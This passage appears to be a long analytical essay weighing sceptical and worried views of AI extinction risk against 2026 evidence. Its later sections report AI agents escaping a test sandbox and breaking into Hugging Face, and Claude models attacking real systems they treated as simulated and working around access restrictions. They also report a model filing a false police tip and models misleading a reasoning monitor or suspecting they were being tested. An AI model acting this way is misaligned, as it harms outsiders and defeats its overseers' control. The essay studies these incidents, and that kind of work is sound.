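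Forlini reports that an OpenAI safety researcher also blamed the laboratories' poor understanding of cybersecurity, and thought it one of the main reasons AI might do "great harm to the world". LeCun agrees about the problem but is relaxed because engineers could fix it. That is reassuring only if the people in charge are likely to do so, and LeCun himself says that many laboratories lack a basic understanding of security.

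### Andrew Ng's one in ten million

Ng calls the extinction warnings science fiction and has long separated them from other worries about AI. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, from 2023, he called bias, unfairness and economic displacement real concerns, and AGI and "evil sentient killer robots" more distant and speculative ones. Later that year, Constantin reports, he told a US Senate forum that AI had roughly a one in 10 million chance of causing human extinction over a century.

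This figure is a million times smaller than Hinton's lower estimate of 10%, although Hinton's covers a shorter period. If Ng is right, the expected loss is 800 lives, compared with 80 million at a 1% risk, so governments should spend almost nothing on preventing extinction and focus on other problems.

To be so confident, though, Ng must find at least part of the argument for catastrophe extremely implausible. If its five steps were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 4% for the chance of catastrophe to be one in 10 million. If the first step is certain, as LeCun more or less accepts, the other four would need to average less than 2% each, and one of them is the race between companies, for which there is already good evidence. If Ng instead thinks one step is almost impossible, he would have to say which one and why. Constantin gives no calculation behind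 his number.

In Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, Josh Marshall complains that AI developers put probabilities on things they have no framework for estimating. He is writing about estimates of 10% or 50%, but his complaint applies equally to an estimate of one in 10 million.

Calling an idea science fiction doesn't show it is false, since novelists wrote about voyages to the Moon before anyone went there. Constantin points out that the European Union's AI Act lists loss of control as a risk in the same passage as cyberattacks and help with making weapons. This shows that lawmakers took the idea seriously, but it isn't evidence that loss of control will happen.

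Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, makes a stronger claim than Ng, but about a much shorter period. In September he said there was "a 0% chance" that 2030 would be the end of the world, as Hong (2026) reports in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*. He also said that concerns about AI safety are legitimate and that companies should put more engineers to work on it. Huang was speaking as an executive dismissing a frightening date, and Hong reports no estimate behind the figure.

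### Gary Marcus and the last step

Marcus takes critics of the AI laboratories more seriously than LeCun or Ng does. In *Two dire warnings* (Marcus, 2026), he wrote that Jacob Coxon exaggerated what AI would do soon but gave a plausible and disconcerting account of the thinking inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Marcus finds the idea of extinction by 2030 absurd. He doesn't believe that machines are trying to take over, "at least not at present nor anytime soon". He also doesn't believe they are superintelligent yet, though he presumes they will be eventually.

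Marcus's main objection is that even if machines were superintelligent, wanted power and somehow couldn't be unplugged, it wouldn't follow that they could kill every human being. He says he has never seen anyone who warns of extinction deal with this step in a sophisticated way. He found Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book weak on this point, and he thinks people who warn of extinction know nothing about how wars work, although they are in effect predicting one. The objection is strong, because eight billion people live in very different places and the worst wars and epidemics in history left most of humanity alive.

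People who warn of catastrophe often answer requests for a detailed scenario with an analogy to chess. A beginner can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without knowing which move will be decisive, so it may be unreasonable to ask for the exact plan of a much cleverer opponent. The analogy explains why a detailed scenario might be missing, but it gives no reason to think that the machines would win. The beginner's confidence comes from knowing the rules and the grandmaster's record, and there is no record of superintelligent machines fighting people.

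Marcus's objection also leaves open an existential catastrophe that most people survive, such as permanent rule by AI systems.

Marcus is open to strict rules. In 2023, he told the US Senate that AI should go through a safety review before wide release, as new drugs do. He was already calling the existential threat "overblown" that year, according to The Star's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* (2023). Hinton now wants something similar to the review Marcus proposed, though he thinks extinction is far more likely than Marcus does.

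### Who gains from the warnings

Many sceptics say the warnings are good for business, but they disagree about how. LeCun thinks they make the companies' products sound powerful. Marcus thinks investors give the companies billions more whenever somebody says AI will kill everyone. Ng told the Senate forum that large companies were using fear to get rules that would "pull up the ladder" against new competitors. Huang, by contrast, suspects the companies of wanting fewer legal obligations, and says they are "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have". Jordan thinks companies about to go public could use the warnings as an excuse, telling shareholders that they missed a target because they put saving humanity first.

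A company could want both new rules that burden its rivals and protection from existing laws, so Ng and Huang might both be right. LeCun's position is harder to make consistent. He told Forlini that saying AI can kill us all is "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". He also called Dario Amodei "deluded" and accused him of being secretly devoted to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about AI. Amodei denies being an adherent. If Amodei is deluded, he believes his own warnings, so this accusation differs from one of cynical salesmanship. Marcus also thinks that at least some of the companies believe their warnings, even if the warnings have made them richer.

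Anthropic said in a statement reported by Fortune (2025) that Amodei had called for a national transparency standard covering all AI developers, including Anthropic. This rebuts the charge that he wants rules only for others, but it doesn't fully answer Ng, because a rich company can afford paperwork that might ruin a small one. Ng took the wave of warnings in September 2026 for a campaign, but Constantin's outlet investigated and found people imitating one another without any coordination.

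The commercial explanation also fits Hinton and Bengio poorly. Hinton gave up his job at Google to speak freely, and Jordan himself treats Bengio as a different case because Bengio works directly on safety. Both still have interests, however. Bengio's laboratory depends on governments believing the danger is real, and Marcus estimates that people who warn of doom have raised close to a billion dollars, perhaps more.

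Sceptics also have businesses to protect. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if AI development slowed, and Ng backs AI start-ups. On the day LeCun spoke in Seoul and dismissed fears of an AI takeover, he also told Korean industry that it could play an important part in developing world models, the technology his company is building, according to Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*. The argument about leaky sandboxes suits his business too. His company, AMI Labs, is building its world models for industrial customers, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, and those customers would want to hear that engineering can make AI safe.

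None of this settles who is right. If a chief executive would warn of catastrophe whether or not the danger was real, because warnings attract investors, then a listener learns nothing from the warning. The listener should base the probability of catastrophe on the other evidence, not lower it to zero because the speaker is greedy. The same applies to a chip-maker who would deny the danger in either case.

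A statement is better evidence when the speaker gives something up to make it. Suppose researchers were three times as likely to resign in protest if the danger was real as if it was not. Someone who had put the probability that the danger was real at 10% should then raise it to 25% after hearing of a resignation. But nobody has measured that ratio, and Jordan would put it much lower because he thinks young researchers who resign know they will attract attention and enjoy feeling virtuous.

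## The case that slower and present harms matter more

Some people who doubt the extinction warnings still expect AI to do great harm. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the harm will build up over decades and mostly resemble what earlier technologies did to workers and politics. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two of the AI industry's best-known critics, point to people AI systems are hurting now. Neither argument depends on LeCun's claim that language models are a dead end.

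### Invention, products and diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet. They consider AI a major technology but call it "normal" because they think people can keep control of it, as they have of other powerful tools, without drastic laws or a scientific breakthrough.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide progress into stages of invention, innovation and diffusion. Researchers first invent a new method, such as the language model. In the innovation stage, companies turn the method into products. Diffusion follows as people and firms start using the products and reorganise their work around them, which may also require new laws and habits. A breakthrough can speed up invention without speeding up the later stages.

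Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with electric power gained little at first. The large gains came only when they rearranged whole factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers. That took until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station opened.

Some products also have to learn slowly in the real world. The program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through similar practice and correction, but this took over two decades because a crash does far more harm than a lost game.

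People do not necessarily use a product just because they have instant access to it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users turned to them on a given day. OpenAI then released GPT-5, which switches to such a model automatically, and use rose dramatically. The episode shows that habits change slowly, but also that a company can sometimes bypass them with one design decision.

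Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Their main example is a tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly predicting diagnoses that doctors had already made. The example shows why hospitals should be cautious about complex models, but also that they are not always cautious enough, since they were using the tool while it had this fault.

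### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor avoid the word "intelligence" and distinguish capability (what a system can do) from power (the ability to change one's environment). Human biology has hardly changed since prehistory, but human power has grown enormously through knowledge and tools. They see AI as another tool, so they think an AI acting alone should be compared with people who have AI to help them.

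Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely. The fear is that more capable systems will gain power, and that people will then lose control of them. Alignment research tries to ensure that a powerful system behaves well. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the system from becoming powerful, by giving each program only the access its task needs, making its actions reversible and installing automatic cut-offs. They wrote in their guide that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

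This argument depends on companies keeping people in charge even when it would be cheaper not to. In chess, a human partner adds almost nothing to a strong program. Narayanan and Kapoor think few important tasks are like that, and in 2025 they made two testable predictions, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If many tasks turn out to be like chess, human supervisors will mostly slow the work down, and firms that remove them will gain an advantage. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this "ever-present temptation" and rely on the cost of errors, backed by regulation, to restrain it.

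A system would also have to earn trust before anyone gave it important decisions. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as fast as possible and it stole them, its owner would switch it off long before it ran a factory. This is a good reply to stories about machines that take instructions too literally, but it is weaker against a system that behaves properly only during tests. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it.

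Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show this. They think it resembles the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid either was on course to hit or wasn't, and further measurements could show which. The possibility of ruling out misalignment is a good reason to do the research, but a weaker reason to put off preparing, because people would not have ignored the asteroid if the estimate had still been 2% in 2031.

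### What Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in 2026

The journalist Derek Thompson responded to Kapoor and Narayanan's argument in May, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026). He agreed that AI would change the labour market slowly but thought its dangers were abnormal. Kapoor and Narayanan conceded in their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption", so slow diffusion offers no protection against misuse.

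Narayanan and Kapoor's case on misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. For years, security researchers have used automated tools to find software flaws on a scale no person could match. Attackers could download the same tools, but defenders gained more because they had better access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect the next transition to be smooth, and think poorly defended schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk.

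They want governments to invest in resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and recover from it, more than in limits on who may build or release powerful models. Inspectors can track the enriched uranium that a nuclear weapon needs, but AI has no equivalent. They estimated that models anyone can download were only months behind the best ones. A government that relied on limits would therefore gain little time, and might be unprepared when somebody got around them. They accept that restricting access might help in the short run, and a few months could matter a lot to a hospital that used them to repair its systems.

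Their position on recursive self-improvement has moved further. In the 2025 guide they thought AI researchers were nowhere close to it, and admitted in a footnote that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if someone achieved it. In July 2026, Narayanan told a machine-learning conference in Seoul that the framework holds "unless and until" such a discontinuity occurs. In his published talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he now considers self-improvement achievable in the laboratory but denies that superintelligence would automatically follow. New medicines, for instance, would still need clinical trials that often take 10 to 15 years.

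Narayanan also said the reliability of AI agents had risen by only five or ten percentage points over roughly two years in which their capability rose sharply. An agent that scores 70% might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, so a business can use it for those. Or it might fail unpredictably on 30% of its attempts at any task, which makes it nearly useless for automation. He said none of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished between these two cases.

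Later evidence has weakened another of Narayanan's arguments. He said that language models seemed "nowhere close" to the great leaps of insight in human science, with possible exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* (2026) that in November, Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. It is hard to call that a narrow exception. But a computer can check a proof, so the result is consistent with Narayanan's broader claim that AI is much weaker where nobody can easily check the answer.

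Narayanan and Kapoor have tested that claim with others. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues, 2026), they gave AI agents the main questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The researchers who had written the papers graded the results and rejected both. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but they abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first day, and both spent less than half of their budget for using AI models. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the test's weaknesses in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026). It covered only two papers, and the graders knew an AI had written the work and might have preferred their own approach. The test is useful evidence about agents in mid-2026, but new models could soon make it out of date.

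### Progress inside the companies

People who fear a loss of control can accept nearly everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about hospitals and factories, but they reply that slow diffusion in the economy does not limit what AI can do inside the companies that build it. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, writes that this group expects recursive self-improvement within a few years and superintelligence soon afterwards. This would not depend on other businesses adopting AI, because an AI company can use its own model as soon as it works, and its staff are unusually keen to do so.

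Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their guide that risks arise when AI "is deployed, not when it is developed". That is hard to reconcile with the attack on Hugging Face in July, since OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment. A company that lets agents run code on its own computers has deployed them in the sense that matters for safety, even if it has no customers for them yet. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI's effects could be gradual at first and still become unlike those of any earlier technology.

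Narayanan and Kapoor answer that research has bottlenecks too, and they cite Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of software engineering. Making that third a hundred times faster would make the whole job only about 1.5 times faster. But if AI could make 90% of AI research a hundred times faster, research as a whole would go about nine times faster. The overall speedup therefore depends heavily on how much of the research AI cannot speed up, and a test with two papers can't measure that.

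The outside world may also slow benefits more than harms, since a cure for cancer needs clinical trials and breaking into a computer doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in May that a human attacker can skip the slow process of adoption, and an AI system acting against its developers could skip it too. Their argument is therefore much stronger about the economy than about loss of control, and they say a reader can accept one part without the other.

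### Harms already under way

Narayanan and Kapoor argue against drastic limits on future systems. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, points out that their argument does not extend to laws about today's harms, such as deepfakes and lost jobs. Gebru and Bender have concentrated on such harms for years. Gebru, a computer scientist, co-led Google's ethical AI team until 2020 and then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute. Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington. In 2021 they and two colleagues published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the costs and biases of ever larger language models.

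When the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter in 2023, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied that the harms of "so-called AI" are real and present, and come from the people and companies that deploy it. They listed worker exploitation, the taking of other people's data to train profitable products, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They argued that talk of powerful digital minds hides who is responsible for these harms by directing attention to the possible goals of future machines instead of the current actions of companies.

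Researchers have measured some of these harms. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial programs that identify a person's sex from a photograph. The error rate was at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men but reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women. A year later, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted future medical spending as a stand-in for illness. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm rated Black patients as healthier than they were. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

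This evidence is much better than anything available about extinction, because it concerns real systems and people. The hospital algorithm is also a clear case of reward mis-specification, the same fault that worries Stuart Russell. But a certain harm is not necessarily larger than a possible one. Geoffrey Hinton drew this contrast in 2023 when he told CNN that Gebru's concerns were not "existentially serious", as Kasirzadeh (2024) recalls in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% will probably agree with him. Gebru would reject the estimate, and she could add that a person denied medical care has already suffered a serious loss.

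People who focus on present harms can still favor strict limits on AI. In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, because engineers test a product against a defined use. They wanted developers to build systems with a clear and limited purpose instead. A government that followed this argument might restrict frontier models more tightly than many people who fear extinction would.

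Some critics also think Narayanan and Kapoor make AI sound too acceptable. In November 2026 the education writer Audrey Watters argued against their label in a talk to a California State University audience, which she published as *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026).

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Critics argue in several ways that extinction warnings distract from present harms. An essay in Undark suggests that AI companies find it much cheaper to draw attention to a hypothetical threat than to deal with the damage they are doing now. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) criticises technology leaders for presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself* (Albergotti, 2026), written after Jacob Coxon's resignation, warns that people who blindly believe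 the predictions of death will miss real risks, such as economic upheaval.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about AI catastrophe makes people worry less about present harms. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its present harms or stressed its benefits, then said how much various risks concerned them. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Overall, participants worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones.

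The sample is large, and the result is good evidence that ordinary readers don't have a fixed amount of worry to share out. Hoes had no obvious wish to defend the extinction warnings, since she called them "sci-fi doom" in her post announcing the finding. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an essay quoting that post, argues that concern about one AI risk usually goes together with concern about others. Gilardi similarly said in a University of Zurich statement that public debate should not be "either-or".

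The experiments can't show what happens when people have to divide limited money, time or space. A foundation cannot spend the same dollar on bias audits and on alignment research, a legislative committee can hold only so many hearings, and an editor has only one front page. Hoes and Gilardi studied members of the public, who could say they were very worried about everything without giving anything up. The experiments also measured answers given soon after people read a few headlines. Months of intense coverage, like that of autumn 2026, might have a different effect.

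Government action offers some indirect evidence on whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Brookings observed that policymakers had turned away from existential risk at the Paris AI summit in 2025, and approved because resources were limited. If extinction talk had been the main obstacle to action on present harms, such action should then have become easier. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor complained in May 2026 that the US government had taken no concrete steps even on measures both sides support, such as transparency and audits. They attribute this to the federal government being bad at ordinary policymaking. That explanation fits the American case better than distraction does, though it doesn't rule out distraction in research funding or the press.

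### Small harms that add up

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, disputes that present harms and existential risk are separate subjects. Most writers on existential risk imagine a decisive catastrophe, in which a very powerful system suddenly kills people or takes control. Kasirzadeh describes an accumulative one, in which smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

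She borrows the idea from the study of complex systems, where the failure of one part can overload the others. Suppose ten power lines each carry 80 units of electricity and can each carry 100. If one fails, the other nine carry about 89 units each. If a second fails, the remaining eight carry 100 each, which is their limit, and the grid still works. A third failure puts about 114 units on each remaining line, and the whole grid goes down. Someone who had watched the first two failures might have concluded that the grid withstood them well.

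Kasirzadeh applies this to society in a thought experiment set in 2040. AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, criminals use household devices to attack power grids, and laboratories with little expertise can make dangerous pathogens. Surveillance, economic disruption and the loss of rights put society under further strain. Each problem makes the others harder to deal with. For example, a public that no longer trusts official information will respond badly to an epidemic.

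If Kasirzadeh is right, people who work on disinformation or surveillance are also working on existential risk, and have less reason to compete with people who study takeover. But her scenario shows only that such a collapse is conceivable, and she gives no probability for it. Societies adapt to shocks, as banks and software companies did when computer worms became common. Civilisations have recovered from terrible wars and epidemics, so she needs a further argument that this collapse would be permanent. Narayanan and Kapoor share her interest in gradual harm but doubt that it would be existential. They also object that her account relies heavily on attackers, whereas they worry about what ordinary companies will do for profit.

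In a milder version of her claim, AI could leave a country worse off for decades without causing collapse or extinction. RAND (2026), a US research institute, warned in July that damaging AI incidents may become a lasting feature of life, so that AI's value will depend on how far its benefits exceed the harm from accidents and misuse.

The two agendas overlap only in part. Better security for hospitals and power grids would help against criminals, gradual breakdown and a rogue AI system. Other measures would advance one agenda and do little or nothing for the other, such as correcting a medical algorithm biased against some patients or building a perfect sandbox to keep an AI from escaping a laboratory.

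## What AI progress and recent incidents show

Much of the dispute is about systems that don't exist yet, but people on every side have also made claims about what AI can do now, how it behaves and how fast it is improving. The events of 2026 bear on many of these claims.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In May, Yann LeCun told Axios that AI was "still not very good at reasoning". On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The proof was 17 million lines long, and independent mathematicians confirmed it within a day using several checking programs. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a solution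 to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Their solution was stronger than one OpenAI had released in September.

Claude had human help in proving the Riemann hypothesis. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge began in an easier area of mathematics, then steered the work towards one in which he thought two ideas might combine. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. No one yet has a version of the proof that people can read, so mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but do not yet understand why. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt to write a readable version ran past 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

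Even so, LeCun's remark in May no longer holds for mathematics. The proof needed a step that nobody had found, and a system that only repeated what people already knew could not have supplied it. By October LeCun had made an exception for mathematics and software, so the proof is consistent with his later view. Narayanan's question of how well AI reasons where nobody can easily check the answer remains open.

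### Judgement in AI research

AI research is the field that matters most here, because AI would need good research judgement to improve itself without much human help. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures part of this judgement. It defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, but it supplies the problem and tests only the other two abilities.

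Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight new tasks in areas such as training language models and making them resist malicious prompts. The model being tested planned each experiment and drew conclusions from it, while a separate AI agent, which was the same for every model, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use one high-end chip for up to 40 hours. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt as the standard. The 24 experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford.

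The main measure is how much computing time a model needs to match a person's result. If the best expert needs 20 hours to reach a score and the model needs 10, the model gets a 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert. The best models' scores doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and have doubled about every three months since.

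Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the quality of the final solutions, regardless of how long the models took. On this measure the models doubled their score only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Models are reaching an expert's result much sooner than they used to, but they are not improving on that result at the same rate.

The models also invented nothing. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the final solutions and about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts, and it found no structural component that was new to the research literature. The human experts didn't invent anything on these tasks either. Of their solutions, 92% used or combined existing methods, and the rest modified one. The tasks may not have required invention, so they can't show whether people are better at it.

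Two other weaknesses matter more. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its results. Jaffe and Sherburn also tested two models on four tasks with the scoring method hidden, as it often is in real research, and the models' scores fell by about half. With only four tasks, that drop could be due to chance.

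AI has done less well at choosing research problems. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared AI with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions, which most political scientists would also fail to do. Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of the published research but fell far short on specific approaches. This method would give a low score to an excellent idea that nobody else had.

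Scoring research taste is difficult because experts disagree about it. Anthropic built a set of 92 comparisons between proposals for AI safety research, and estimated that human researchers would agree with its labels only 77% of the time. Still, the available studies all suggest that AI has become very good at working on a question someone has set, but is less good at deciding which question to ask. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's doubts about open-ended research therefore still hold in a narrower form. It is unclear how much protection this limit gives, because a company could let its researchers choose the questions and still go much faster by having AI work on them.

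### The physical world

LeCun's claim that AI is "completely helpless" in the physical world is now too strong. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid robot on ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that a humanoid robot running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success.

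A weaker version of LeCun's claim still holds: AI remains much less skilled with objects than with text, though the gap is closing. A simulation leaves out much of what makes a kitchen difficult, and a production line presents the same parts repeatedly. Neither result shows a robot doing unfamiliar housework as well as the ten-year-old in LeCun's example, and a 39% failure rate would be unacceptable in most homes.

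### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious incidents of 2026 happened entirely in software. In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It ran them in a sandbox with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The models escaped the sandbox, attacked part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes much of the activity to an unreleased research model and describes the models' actions as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test.

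LeCun blamed a badly designed sandbox, and the report partly supports him. In May, agents had already used an internal software tool to communicate with one another, which nobody had intended, and in early July they compromised the tool and caused an outage. OpenAI also says that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the break-in as unsafe. But the agents escaped through a flaw that nobody had known about. Engineers can fix a flaw once they know about it, but they can't promise there are no others, and a more capable model will be better at finding them.

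### Anthropic's models on real systems

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models had been told there was no internet access, and Anthropic at first concluded that they had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated.

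In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation. It had reexamined the three known incidents and found a fourth. It now thought the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used a password or key leaked from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that this was a simulation.

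Anthropic tested that explanation by restarting the model from points partway through the incident and changing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed individual pieces of the original evidence to copies of the model that had not been working on the task. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system, which suggests that the effort to finish the task had distorted the model's judgement.

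Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack, partly because the company had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An unreleased research model stopped as soon as it realised the systems were real, but in most reruns it carried on.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes cases in which Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, worked around restrictions to reach data that required payment or an access token, and submitted a sensitive form. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal effects and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

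Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks and carry them out on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved killing, the model submitted a police tip form saying it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited actions such as making purchases and creating accounts, but not submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works.

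### Bad engineering or early loss of control

Both explanations of these incidents have some merit. Anthropic believes its four break-ins would not have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated, and a carelessly written list of forbidden actions partly caused the false police tip. But nobody told Mythos 5 to attack outsiders, and a well-aligned model would have behaved acceptably even when someone made a security mistake.

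The explanations make different predictions. If the problem is mainly bad engineering, we would expect break-ins to become rare once companies isolate their tests, and a model to stop when it has good evidence that an action is real and forbidden. If the incidents are early signs of loss of control, we would expect some models to carry on despite such evidence, seek access that their task does not require, and hide what they have done or resist attempts to stop them. We would also expect more capable models to do these things more often.

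The evidence so far is mixed. Mythos 5 ignored strong evidence that its targets were real, but Anthropic found no sign in any of the four incidents that a model had goals beyond its task, coordinated with other agents or tried to conceal its actions. When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Reassuring results like this one are weaker evidence because models often suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of cases in an alignment test.

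None of these incidents amounted to full loss of control, but people can't stop a problem they haven't noticed. Anthropic's fourth break-in happened in January, and the company didn't find it until August. Anthropic later tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning, but it missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated. A model can mislead a monitor in this way without intending to deceive anyone, so the absence of hidden goals is only partly reassuring.

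Most of this evidence comes from companies investigating themselves. Anthropic has given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to its transcripts and staff for a separate investigation. METR's findings will be more useful if they cover how the models behave when nothing suggests they are being tested. For now, the most reasonable reading is that poor engineering gave the models the opportunity and a real fault in alignment led them to take it. Better sandboxes would prevent many such incidents but not correct the models' recklessness.

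### Can AI help a novice with biology?

Dario Amodei's fear about biological weapons depends on whether AI can guide an inexperienced person through difficult laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested part of this in a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Chance decided who got AI help, so any large difference between the groups would probably be due to the AI. Models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of biology tasks.

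This is better evidence than a model's score on a written exam, because laboratory work also takes manual skill and practice. It counts against the claim that the chatbots of 2025 could turn almost anyone into a competent virologist. But a statistically non-significant result does not prove that the help was useless. If a trial of this size had two equal groups, and 10% of the people without AI completed the tasks, about 28% of the people with AI would have to succeed for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. It could easily miss a smaller improvement, which might still matter if millions of people had access to the model.

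Newer models may also give better help than those in the trial. The rapid improvement that Jaffe and Sherburn found in AI research began in December 2025, after the trial's models came out. Better advice might help someone work out why an experiment had failed, though it would not give a novice manual skill. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic now says its models may provide significant help to people who want to make weapons. Anthropic does not think they can replace scarce human expertise, which is its threshold for the more serious danger of novel weapons.

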